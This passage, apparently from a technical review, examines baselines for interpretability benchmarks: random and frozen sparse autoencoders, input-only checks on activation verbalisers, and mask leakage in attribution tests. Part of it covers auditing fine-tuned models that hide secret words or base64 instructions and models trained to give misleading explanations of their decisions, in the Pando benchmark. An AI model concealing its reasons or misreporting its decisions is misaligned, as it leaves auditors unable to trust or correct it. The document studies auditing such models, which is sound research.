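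|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 (92%) | 0.659 (72%) | 0.728 (104%) |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 (67%) | 0.692 (87%) | 0.554 (25%) |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 (56%) | 0.638 (62%) | 0.641 (64%) |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. Picking the best of three baselines for each metric favours the baselines, just as picking the best of several SAEs would favour the SAEs.

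The percentages for causal editing assume a floor of 0.5. An edit that does nothing fails to change the target fact but leaves every other fact alone, so it should score about 0.5. A failed SAE on Llama 3 8B provides some accidental support for this. This frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. On that model and on layer 19 of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines match the trained SAEs in those settings only because nothing there does much better than an edit with no effect. Only layer 12 therefore gives a useful comparison for causal editing.

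### How picking the best latent inflates a score

Sparse probing reports on one latent chosen from 73,728, and a choice from so many candidates would look good even if all of them were useless. Suppose that each latent is a coin flip, right half the time about any text. On 100 texts, its measured accuracy varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 73,728 independent draws lies about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, which gives

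$$0.50 + 4.3 \times 0.05 \approx 0.72$$

With 1,000 texts the figure drops to about 0.57. Choosing the latent on one set of texts and scoring it on another brings a coin flip's score back to 0.50.

Testing on fresh texts removes only part of a large dictionary's advantage, because random directions differ in how well they line up with a concept. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about $1/48$. The best of 73,728 random directions would be about 4.3 standard deviations above zero, which gives a cosine of about 0.09 with any given concept. If the activations varied in only about 100 of those dimensions, the best cosine would be around 0.4. This alignment arises by chance, but it also holds on new texts. Korznikov and colleagues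 conclude that the size of the dictionary alone can inflate sparse probing scores.

A fair baseline should therefore offer as many candidates as the real explainer. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, the number of candidates in the baseline changed the result. A classifier built on SAE features predicted the number of participants in a trial with an error that was, on average, 15.7 participants smaller than that of a classifier built on 107 random directions. Its error was not clearly different from that of a classifier built on 408 random directions.

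The same study also contains a result in favour of SAEs, which kept their advantage when features were chosen and scored on separate data. For each attribute of a trial, the study chose the single best feature on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value) was 0.399 for SAE features, 0.221 for random directions and 0.137 for individual neurons.

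### How random the baselines are

Korznikov and colleagues' paper does not seem to have drawn a dedicated published reply so far, but its own tables support several objections.

The soft-frozen decoder, the baseline that does best overall, has learned a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can point that component anywhere. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 directions being able to align fully with an arbitrary feature is below $10^{-315}$. This is correct for full alignment, but a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, nearly 30 times the typical value for a random direction in this space. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the free component to about 0.31, sparse probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing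 from 0.728 to 0.681. These losses are small, so the directions' freedom to move does not explain most of the performance.

There is also a good reason to include the soft-frozen baseline. In an ordinary SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against a final value of 0.86, while most of the decoder directions had hardly moved. At that stage, the ordinary SAE was not so different from a soft-frozen one. However, the reported similarities stop at 10% of training, so they do not show how far the directions had moved by the end.

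The strictly frozen versions do much worse on some tests. The frozen decoder reconstructs the activations poorly and achieves only a quarter of the gain on causal editing. Its score of 0.692 on sparse probing also depended partly on the data, because its random directions were drawn from a distribution matched to the covariance of real activations. With directions drawn uniformly at random, it scored 0.669, or 76% of the gain. Across all settings, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen variants in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

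The interpretability result has a more basic problem, which is that freezing the decoder does not randomise what the detection test measures. A detection score concerns when a latent is active. That depends on the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen, whether softly or strictly. Freezing the encoder does randomise what the test measures, and it led to far worse scores. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90, so detection scores can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one. I take the near tie of 0.87 and 0.90 as evidence that good detection scores do not require well-learned decoder directions, which is a narrower claim than that random SAEs are as interpretable as trained ones.

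Sparse probing does worst in these comparisons. On both Gemma layers and on Llama, for two types of SAE, the best baseline achieved between 75% and 99% of the trained SAE's gain. A high sparse probing score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also checked reconstruction on artificial data where the true directions were known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of latents and sparsity, and counted how many of the true directions each one recovered.

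When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered three features out of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

The mix of common and rare features helps explain the result. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance with those alone, and the SAEs did recover mostly common features. They note that their artificial features, unlike real ones, occur independently of one another, but they found the same ranking of SAE types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features. TopK's lead did not carry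 over to Gemma, however, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other types.

### Choosing a null that answers the question

A badly chosen null can make a benchmark look better or worse than it is. If Heap and colleagues had used only the noise control, fuzzing would have passed easily, because the trained model scored well above that control. But fuzzing failed against the re-randomised models. The step-0 model was also easier to beat than the re-randomised ones on several measures, perhaps because training changes the overall size of a model's weights and only the re-randomised models keep the trained size.

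In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised the opposite worry about the saliency tests, arguing that the image tasks had introduced a confound. For example, if the object to classify is also the most prominent thing in the picture, a map can outline it both before and after randomisation for different reasons. On simple tasks of their own design, some of the faults earlier attributed to the saliency methods looked like artefacts of the image tasks. A null result therefore depends on the test items as well as the explainer, and a reviewer should include items for which a trained and a random model would need visibly different explanations.

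*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes several null models that fall between fully trained and fully random. One has only a single block of layers randomised, which tests whether an explanation depends on what that block learned. Another is taken from partway through training, which tests whether the explanation depends on the later part of training.

For new types of SAE, Korznikov and colleagues recommend a short protocol:

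1. Train all three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Score all four on every metric that will serve as evidence of meaningful features.
3. Repeat with several random seeds where possible.
4. Report the gap for each metric separately, without a single pass or fail.

The evidence above suggests that the builder should also state in advance which baseline is the relevant null for each metric, such as the frozen encoder for detection. The report should give each metric's floor, measured with an explainer that does nothing, because a floor of 0.5 is easy to overlook in a score like causal editing.

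These comparisons take a modest amount of compute. Each of the SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so training an SAE and its three baselines, with three seeds each, takes about 144 GPU-hours. A team without that much compute can still shuffle its descriptions, which requires no training and only one more pass through the scorer.

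## Checking whether the answers can be found without looking inside the model

Null baselines replace part of the model or the explainer with noise. A reviewer also needs *restricted baselines*, which can be capable, fully trained systems but receive only information an outsider could have. If a restricted baseline scores as well as an explainer with white-box access, the score is no evidence that looking inside the model was necessary. Which baseline to use depends on where an outsider might find the answer, which could be the input text, the target model's descriptions of itself, or surface features of an image such as its edges.

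### Answering from the input text

Anyone who has the input text and knows some geography can answer the verbaliser item about the currency of the United States without seeing any activations.

Li and colleagues checked whether a language model could do the same. They compared two verbalisers with an input-only baseline. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about the activations of every token at one layer. Patchscopes needs no fine-tuning. It inserts one token's activation into a model at each layer in turn, producing one answer per layer. An item counts as correct if any of those answers contains the right word. The baseline was the same language model, given the original text and the question but no activations.

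Averaged over six kinds of fact, the baseline and LIT both scored 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B, while Patchscopes scored 0.38 despite its many attempts at each item. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. LIT scored higher than the baseline on some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76 on Llama), and lower on others, such as which country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

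A defender of verbalisers could reply that LIT never saw the text. It had only the activations, so its correct answers must have come from them. Li and colleagues' inversion experiment addresses this reply:

1. They trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations that it produced at layer 15 of Llama.
2. They ran the inverter on activations from the benchmark items, which gave an imperfect copy of each input.
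3. They gave this copy and the question to an ordinary Llama model, which received no activations.

With the activations of all tokens, this procedure averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. With one token's activation it averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 for Patchscopes when also limited to one layer and one attempt. So the activations contain enough of the input text for a model to reconstruct it and answer from general knowledge. LIT may work this way, or it may have read off facts that the target model had recalled, and the results on these items can't show which.

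Sometimes the aim is only to recover the input. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to reconstruct a short text from the activation of its last token, then has a second model answer questions from the reconstruction alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61, against 0.49 for the strongest earlier verbaliser. That is good evidence of how much of a text one activation preserves, but no evidence of what the target model added, because the questions are about the text. Splitting the work between two models also makes it easier to see where an error arose, since a person can read the reconstruction. The second model might still fill gaps from its own knowledge, which can be measured by giving it the questions without the reconstruction.

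Even when a benchmark's answer key is computed from the target model's activations, the answers may be predictable without looking inside the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which a language model learned, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from its hidden states. Earlier work had taken success as evidence that the model could inspect those states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, before any processing by the model, using as many examples as the model had been given. The classifiers matched or beat the model. In a related version of the task, they shuffled the labels used to train the probe that defined the answer key, so that the key no longer followed the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then dropped almost to what it would get by always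 choosing the more common label.

### Facts that only the target model has learned

An input-only baseline can show that an existing benchmark is unsuitable, but a benchmark meant to measure privileged information needs questions that the baseline cannot answer. Li and colleagues wrote biographies and interviews for invented people and fine-tuned a target model on them. Their dataset, PersonaQA, covers six attributes of each person, including country of origin and favourite food. The verbaliser has never seen these biographies, so a correct answer should come from the target model's activations.

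PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, a person's attributes fit what their name suggests. For example, a person with an Italian name is likely to come from Italy. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the attributes to break this link. PersonaQA-Fantasy uses invented people with invented attributes. The table gives accuracy on country of origin with Llama.

| Version | Input-only baseline | Patchscopes | LIT |
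|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of LIT's 0.72 accuracy on the original version came from guessing by name, since its accuracy fell to 0.03 when the names no longer gave clues to the answer. On its own, the original version would have been misleading, because LIT's accuracy there was twice the baseline's, which looks like evidence of privileged information. Li and colleagues suggest that LIT had an advantage in guessing because its fine-tuning had taught it to answer briefly. The scorer reads at most 20 tokens, and the baseline's answers tended to ramble. An input-only baseline therefore needs the same training in answer format as the explainer. Otherwise, beating it is little evidence that the explainer has privileged information.

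When the verbaliser was given activations from the target model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes suggested by the name more often than the shuffled attributes the model had learned.

A score of zero is harder to interpret than a fall from 0.72 to 0.03. On the fantasy version, the verbaliser might have failed because the invented words weren't in its training data, or because the target model had not yet retrieved the fact at the layers that Li and colleagues read. The shuffled version rules out the first explanation, because its answers are ordinary words, but not the second. A linear probe trained on the same activations would serve as a positive control. If the probe can read the attribute and the verbaliser can't, the activations contain the attribute and the verbaliser fails to report it.

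Li and colleagues trained such a probe in a follow-up, using an extended fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute. Its accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, so it found at best a weak signal. The follow-up also tested whether verbalisers do better when they have been trained on the same facts as the target model. After this extra training, LIT averaged 0.24 over the six attributes and Patchscopes 0.35. Li and colleagues then gave the same verbalisers activations from a target model that had not been trained on the personas, where a faithful verbaliser should have had nothing to report. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. Lucky guesses would account for some of this, but the comparison still counts strongly against the verbalisers, because they were no more accurate when the target model had learned the facts.

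### What later verbalisers can do

These results concern two methods and target models of about eight billion parameters. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on a much broader mixture of about a million examples. Some examples asked about a model's system prompt, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked the verbaliser to predict the words before or after those whose activations it had received. All the activations came from ordinary models. Karvonen and colleagues then applied the verbalisers, without further training, to copies of those models that had learned something new through fine-tuning. They report that the verbalisers could recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that the input text did not mention, which LIT could not do on the shuffled and fantasy data.

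Their clearest test uses a guessing game called Taboo. Each of 20 fine-tuned models gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The verbaliser named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. The input text cannot explain this accuracy, because the prompts do not contain the word. Still, 21% would not be much use to an auditor who needed an answer about one particular model.

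Another of their tests is less secure because the prompt contains the answer in encoded form. The target model receives a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of rewriting text as letters and digits, and has learned to obey the instruction without revealing it. The verbaliser scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier white-box method. Base64 has no key and any programmer can decode it, although Karvonen and colleagues write that none of their secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. An input-only baseline with a base64 decoder would be worth running.

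*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a neater control. It studies verbalisers that learn to describe activations well enough for the activations to be reconstructed from the description. The experiment gives the same user message to three Taboo models built on the same base model, then applies a single verbaliser trained on that base model. The verbaliser gives a different answer for each model, whereas one that merely reconstructed the text would give the same answer each time. This reasoning holds only for activations from the shared text. Once the models write their own hints, the texts differ, and a good guesser could work out the secret word from the hints.

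### Asking the model about itself

Karvonen and colleagues also compared their verbaliser with black-box methods. The best of these was to start a user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the target model complete it. The verbaliser matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three kinds of secret. On the third, a prompt did better than the verbaliser, which had access to the activations.

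An auditing benchmark can credit a white-box tool with finding information that a better prompt would have elicited. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and built a benchmark to control for it. They note that AuditBench, for instance, does not limit the number of black-box queries, which makes it hard to tell how much of an investigator's success came from examining the model's internals.

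Each Pando model makes yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten named fields. In one scenario, the fields describe a request to an AI system, including the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and an estimate of risk. A randomly generated decision tree determines the correct answer from one to four of these fields. For example, the answer might be yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow such rules and kept only those that were right more than 95% of the time. They trained 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four tree depths and three kinds of self-explanation, 720 in total.

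The benchmark differs from others in how its models explain their decisions. Some models learned to give their true rule as the reason for a decision, some learned to give no reason, and others learned to cite a false rule that shares no field with the true one.

An agent then sees ten cases with the target model's decisions and predicts the model's decisions on 90 others. One language model proposes a rule from the ten examples, and another applies it. All agents use the same ten cases and the same two language models, and differ only in the additional information they get. The *elicited explanation* agent gets the target model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because". The *gradient* agent is told how sensitive the decision is to each field. *RelP* (relevance patching) is a refined version of the gradient method. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

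| Self-explanation | Ten examples only | Elicited explanation | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Faithful | 73.0 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| Misleading | 75.0 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 78.7 |

Zhong and colleagues put the benefit of gradient methods at 3–5 percentage points when self-explanations are absent or misleading. RelP's gain over the ten examples alone is at least as large when explanations are faithful (6.4 points), but asking the model works even better in that case. Compared with the stronger of the two black-box agents, RelP scores 3.3 points higher with no explanation, 3.7 higher with a misleading one, and 2.4 lower with a faithful one. Each average has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way, but the differences between agents should be less uncertain than that suggests because every agent was tested on the same models and cases.

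The other white-box tools included SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which reads provisional predictions from a model's intermediate layers. None of them beat the ten examples alone by more than half a point. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the importance scores that some of the tools assign to fields. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended mostly on which field was being scored. The logit lens was reading out the contents of the input, much as verbalisers can.

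Pando is a small, artificial setting. Its rules are simple, the field names appear in the input, and the agents cannot choose which cases to ask about. SAEs and circuit tracing failed here, but that does not prove they would fail in an audit of a large model, where the relevant information may take a different form.

### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what a white-box tool can contribute. Let $D$ be the transcript of queries and decisions, $V$ an elicited explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the target model's decision on it. Write $\text{Acc}^*$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, plus $X$. Then

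$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(Y;W \mid D,V,X) = H(Y \mid D,V,X) - H(Y \mid D,V,W,X)$$

and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $I$ is how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already has the transcript, the explanation and the new input. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of about 0.693 nats.

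To prove this bound, let $\eta$ be the probability of a "yes" given everything except $W$. The best predictor chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + |\eta - \frac{1}{2}|$. Learning $W$ changes $\eta$ to some $\eta'$, so accuracy cannot rise by more than the average of $|\eta' - \eta|$. By Pinsker's inequality, $|\eta' - \eta|$ is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The average divergence is $I$, so by Jensen's inequality the average change is at most $\sqrt{I/2}$.

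For a gain of 5 points, the bound requires

$$0.05 \le \sqrt{I/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad I \ge 2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

This is less than 1% of the uncertainty in a coin flip, so the bound will rarely rule out a modest gain. It is mainly useful when the tool's output contains no information beyond the transcript and the explanation, because then the best possible accuracy cannot improve.

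Information from the tool also doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. Suppose an auditor without the tool can predict "yes" with 75% confidence in every case. The tool splits the cases into two equal groups, raising confidence in "yes" to 85% in one and lowering it to 65% in the other. This provides about 0.027 nats of information, so the bound allows a gain of nearly 12 points. But the best prediction is still "yes" in every case, so accuracy remains at 75%.

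A more important limitation is that the bound describes the best possible predictor, while the measured gains come from particular language models. A tool that repeats information already in the transcript can still help a language model that overlooked it. Pando includes a baseline that uses no language model and no internals. It generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a majority vote. With misleading explanations, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%, so the ten examples contained more information than the language models had extracted from them.

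This baseline has an unfair advantage, since it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, while the language models had to infer that. RelP was also better at identifying which fields mattered, with an F1 score of 75.6%, against 70.7% for the voting baseline and 64.2% for the language model with examples alone. RelP probably does supply information from inside the model, but the accuracy gain of 3.7 points is not a clean measure of how much that information helps.

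### Edges and brightness in images

The restricted baseline for image attribution is a simple filter that never consults a model. The Laplace filter compares each pixel with its neighbours. In its simplest form it computes

$$L_{i,j} = x_{i-1,j} + x_{i+1,j} + x_{i,j-1} + x_{i,j+1} - 4x_{i,j}$$

which is zero where brightness is even and large at an edge. If the important object in a picture has sharp edges, this filter will highlight it whatever the classifier has learned.

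*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) compared 16 attribution methods with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge detectors (the Laplace and Sobel filters), random numbers, and the image itself. The benchmark used synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which a T-shaped or L-shaped block, or a combination of the two, determined the class. The answer key was the set of pixels that the shapes covered. When the shapes could appear anywhere on a background of smooth, cloudy noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of the attribution methods. It did so again when the class depended on whether two shapes had the same or opposite brightness. The smoothing probably helped the filter, because it left the shapes with the sharpest edges in the image.

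That benchmark showed that an edge detector could win. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, investigated whether attribution methods respond to the same visual cues. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of them, in one of three training settings:

- **Confounded.** The watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helps to predict the class.
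- **Balanced.** It appears on half of each, so it is no help.
- **No watermark.** The classifier never sees it in training.

The confounded classifiers relied on the watermark. The area under their ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when they classified balanced images, while classifiers trained on balanced images scored 0.89 on both sets. An attribution method that reveals what a classifier has learned should therefore give the watermark far more importance for the confounded classifiers than for those trained on balanced images. Clark and colleagues measured the watermark's importance by dividing the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image.

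For all five attribution methods, the ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, regardless of how the classifier was trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio. Among confounded and balanced classifiers, the type of training explained only 2–3%. The presence of the watermark also explained 39% of the variation for the Laplace filter and 51% for the raw image, neither of which involves a classifier.

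Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that darker pixels had higher numbers, and repeated the experiment. The pictures contained the same information, and the classifiers were about as accurate as before. But in every training setting, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three settings. These methods seem to respond to the size of the pixel values. Deconvolution and another version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance, which is consistent with their responding to edges.

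The methods have a partial defense. A classifier trained on balanced images may process the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. A map that highlights the watermark would then be faithful to the computation, even though the watermark is unrelated to the class. Clark and colleagues reply that such a map is no use for detecting shortcuts, since a user could not tell a classifier that relies on the watermark from one that removes it. Both points seem right, and they concern different claims. The experiment is strong evidence against using these methods, with their default settings, to detect shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the computation. It also covers just one type of network, and training had a small effect in the right direction for every method.

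### Building items that need the model's internals

Restricted baselines are most informative when a benchmark reports several of them, ordered by how much information each one receives. Suppose a verbaliser scores 0.74, while the same language model scores 0.20 with the question alone, 0.55 when it also gets the input text, and 0.70 when it can also question the target model. Only the last 0.04 of the verbaliser's score supports white-box access, and readers couldn't tell this from the 0.74 alone. If that margin is too small, the benchmark's builder has to change the items.

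For verbalisers, Li and colleagues suggest using facts that only the target model has learned, either through fine-tuning or from training data more recent than the verbaliser's. Fine-tuning lets the benchmark's builder control the facts, but the model may store them differently from facts it learned in ordinary training. Using recent data avoids that problem, provided the builder can establish what each model knows.

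They also suggest using items on which the target model and the verbaliser disagree. For example, the builder could collect 200 questions about people for whom the target model has learned one country and the verbaliser would guess another. If the verbaliser gave the target model's answer to 4 of these questions on its own, and to 70 with the target model's activations, that would be good evidence that it reads the target model's knowledge. The builder should also try activations from a copy of the target model that never learned the facts, in case inserting any activations changes the verbaliser's answers. If that yields only 5 or 6 matches, this effect cannot explain the 70.

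The equivalent test for images is to show the same picture to classifiers with different training and score how well the attribution method tells them apart. An edge detector gives the same map for every classifier, so it cannot do better than chance. Clark and colleagues also recommend giving the informative features similar brightness and contrast to their surroundings, so that they blend in. This matters especially for medical benchmarks, where an artificial lesion that stands out can make every method look good.

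In an audit, the black-box agent should get as many queries as the white-box agent, counting every input on which the white-box tool runs. Pando meets this condition because its tools run only on the ten cases that all agents see. The size of the budget also affects the result. With three cases instead of ten, RelP's lead over the examples alone grew to about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading, and the lead narrowed with larger budgets. A benchmark that reports a gain should therefore state the budget it used and ideally report results for several.

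### Tools that only help people ask better questions

A tool that fails all of these tests could still be worth using. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour may not care whether the clue came from the activations or from a well-chosen prompt. Activation oracles, for instance, answer a single direct question, whereas the earlier methods that Karvonen and colleagues compared them with needed pipelines tuned to each task. Saving that effort is useful even on tasks where a black-box method is just as accurate. A benchmark presented only as a measure of success in audits can count better elicitation as success.

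That success does not show that the tool will work on a model that conceals its reasons. Pando reports that the accuracy of the agent that asked the model fell from 81.8% when explanations were faithful to 73.1% when they were misleading, which is lower than if it had ignored the explanation. RelP's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. An auditor seldom knows in advance whether a model's explanations are faithful, so a tool that relies on them is most likely to fail in the audits where a mistake would do the most harm.

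Gradient methods need the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have. If most of a tool's benefit comes from elicitation, the auditor could get that benefit through a chat interface, and the developer would have less reason to hand over the weights.

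## Checking for leakage between the explainer and the scorer

A benchmark can reward poor explanations even if its items require white-box access. The explainer usually knows the target model's prediction, and if anything about the explanation depends on that prediction, the scorer can recover the prediction without learning why the model made it.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into two equally common classes, A and B, and never makes a mistake. An explainer has to mark half of each photograph as unimportant, and it greys out the left half whenever the prediction is A and the right half whenever it is B, whatever the picture shows. A scorer trained on these half-grey pictures will soon predict the classifier's output with 100% accuracy, because a grey left half always means A. The grey half is equally likely to be on either side, so its position carries one bit of information, which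 is enough to distinguish two equally likely classes.

Real explanations have more than enough room to encode a label. An explainer that highlights one pixel in a 28 by 28 image chooses among 784 positions, which can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits. Naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits.

### How a mask gives away the class

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out how the mask, the pattern of kept and removed pixels, affects a common test of feature attribution. The tester removes the pixels that a method ranks highest, fills the gaps, trains a new classifier on the filled images and measures its accuracy. If the method found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall sharply.

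Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image. $I$ is again mutual information, here measured in bits. Then

$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The left side limits how accurate the new classifier can be. Feature information, the quantity the tester wants, is what the remaining pixels add about the class once the mask is known. Mask information is the information about the class in the mask alone. The mitigator is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the gaps are clearly visible in that image, the mitigator is zero and nothing offsets the mask information. The identity holds because the mask and the image together contain a fixed amount of information about the class, regardless of which is considered first.

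The table applies the formula to the half-grey photographs, in bits.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Total, $I(x';C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Undetectable, remaining pixels useless | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Undetectable, remaining pixels allow 80% accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

An undetectable fill reduces the total to the information in the remaining pixels alone. Feature information is zero even in the bottom row, where those pixels are useful, because someone who knows the mask already knows the class. Low feature information therefore doesn't show that the pixels are uninformative.

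Leakage can also make a good method look bad. Rong and colleagues imagine a task where the class is whichever side of the picture an object is on. A sensible attribution method marks the object, the tester removes it, and the new classifier reads the class from the position of the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the method gets a poor rating. In a test that keeps the important pixels and removes the rest, the same leak would raise the score.

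The effect is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images. They also trained a small network to find the filled pixels, and it made almost no errors when every gap had the same fixed colour.

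The attribution method may still be faithful, because a mask that accurately outlines an aeroplane has the shape of an aeroplane, and a classifier can recognise that shape. The 80% result shows that the mask can reveal the class to the scorer, but not whether it does so through an accurate outline or an arbitrary code. In both cases, the retrained classifier's accuracy no longer measures how useful the removed pixels were for classification.

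The proposed fix, Noisy Linear Imputation, makes the gaps harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the averages form a system of equations that can be solved quickly. A little random noise then hides the exact linear pattern. The network that looked for filled pixels made many more mistakes on these images, though it could still find some of those pixels.

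The repair also removed much of a long-standing disagreement between two versions of the test. Testers can delete the most important pixels first or the least important first, and a good attribution method should do well in both orders. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two orders' rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. This suggests that leakage caused much of the disagreement, although two tests can agree and both be wrong.

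### Explainers that learn a code in training

A code can appear without anyone designing it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor must name the class from those features alone. Training rewards the pair for correct answers while limiting how many features the selector may pick.

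The selector can minimize a penalty on the number of features by classifying the input itself and signaling the class through its choice of feature. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature per input, if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. L2X, a method of this kind, came close to that solution on handwritten digits. It selected one pixel per image, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that saw every pixel.

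A new predictor trained on the same selections would simply learn the code again. EVAL-X, the repair that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains a separate evaluator on random selections instead:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x,r);\eta)\right]$$

Here $r$ keeps each feature with probability 0.5, regardless of the input, $m$ hides the others, and $\eta$ are the evaluator's weights. The evaluator learns how feature values relate to the class, but it cannot learn how the selector's choices relate to it. The table gives percentage accuracy on the digits. INVASE is another method that trains both networks together, while REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does.

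| Method | With its own predictor | Under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy falls to about chance for ten digits. REAL-X has an advantage on this test because its training resembles it, but a separate evaluation also gives REAL-X some support. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X had 3.57.

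EVAL-X is less sensitive when the selection encodes only part of the information about the label. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which one variable decides which of two formulas produces the label, and each formula uses its own set of other variables. A selector can leave out the deciding variable because the predictor can infer which formula applies from the other variables selected. On one of these datasets, L2X selected the deciding variable only 24.3% of the time, while REAL-X always selected it. Their accuracies under EVAL-X were nearly the same, at 68.4% and 68.6%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the omission. The area under the ROC curve separated them somewhat better, at 0.742 for L2X and 0.774 for REAL-X.

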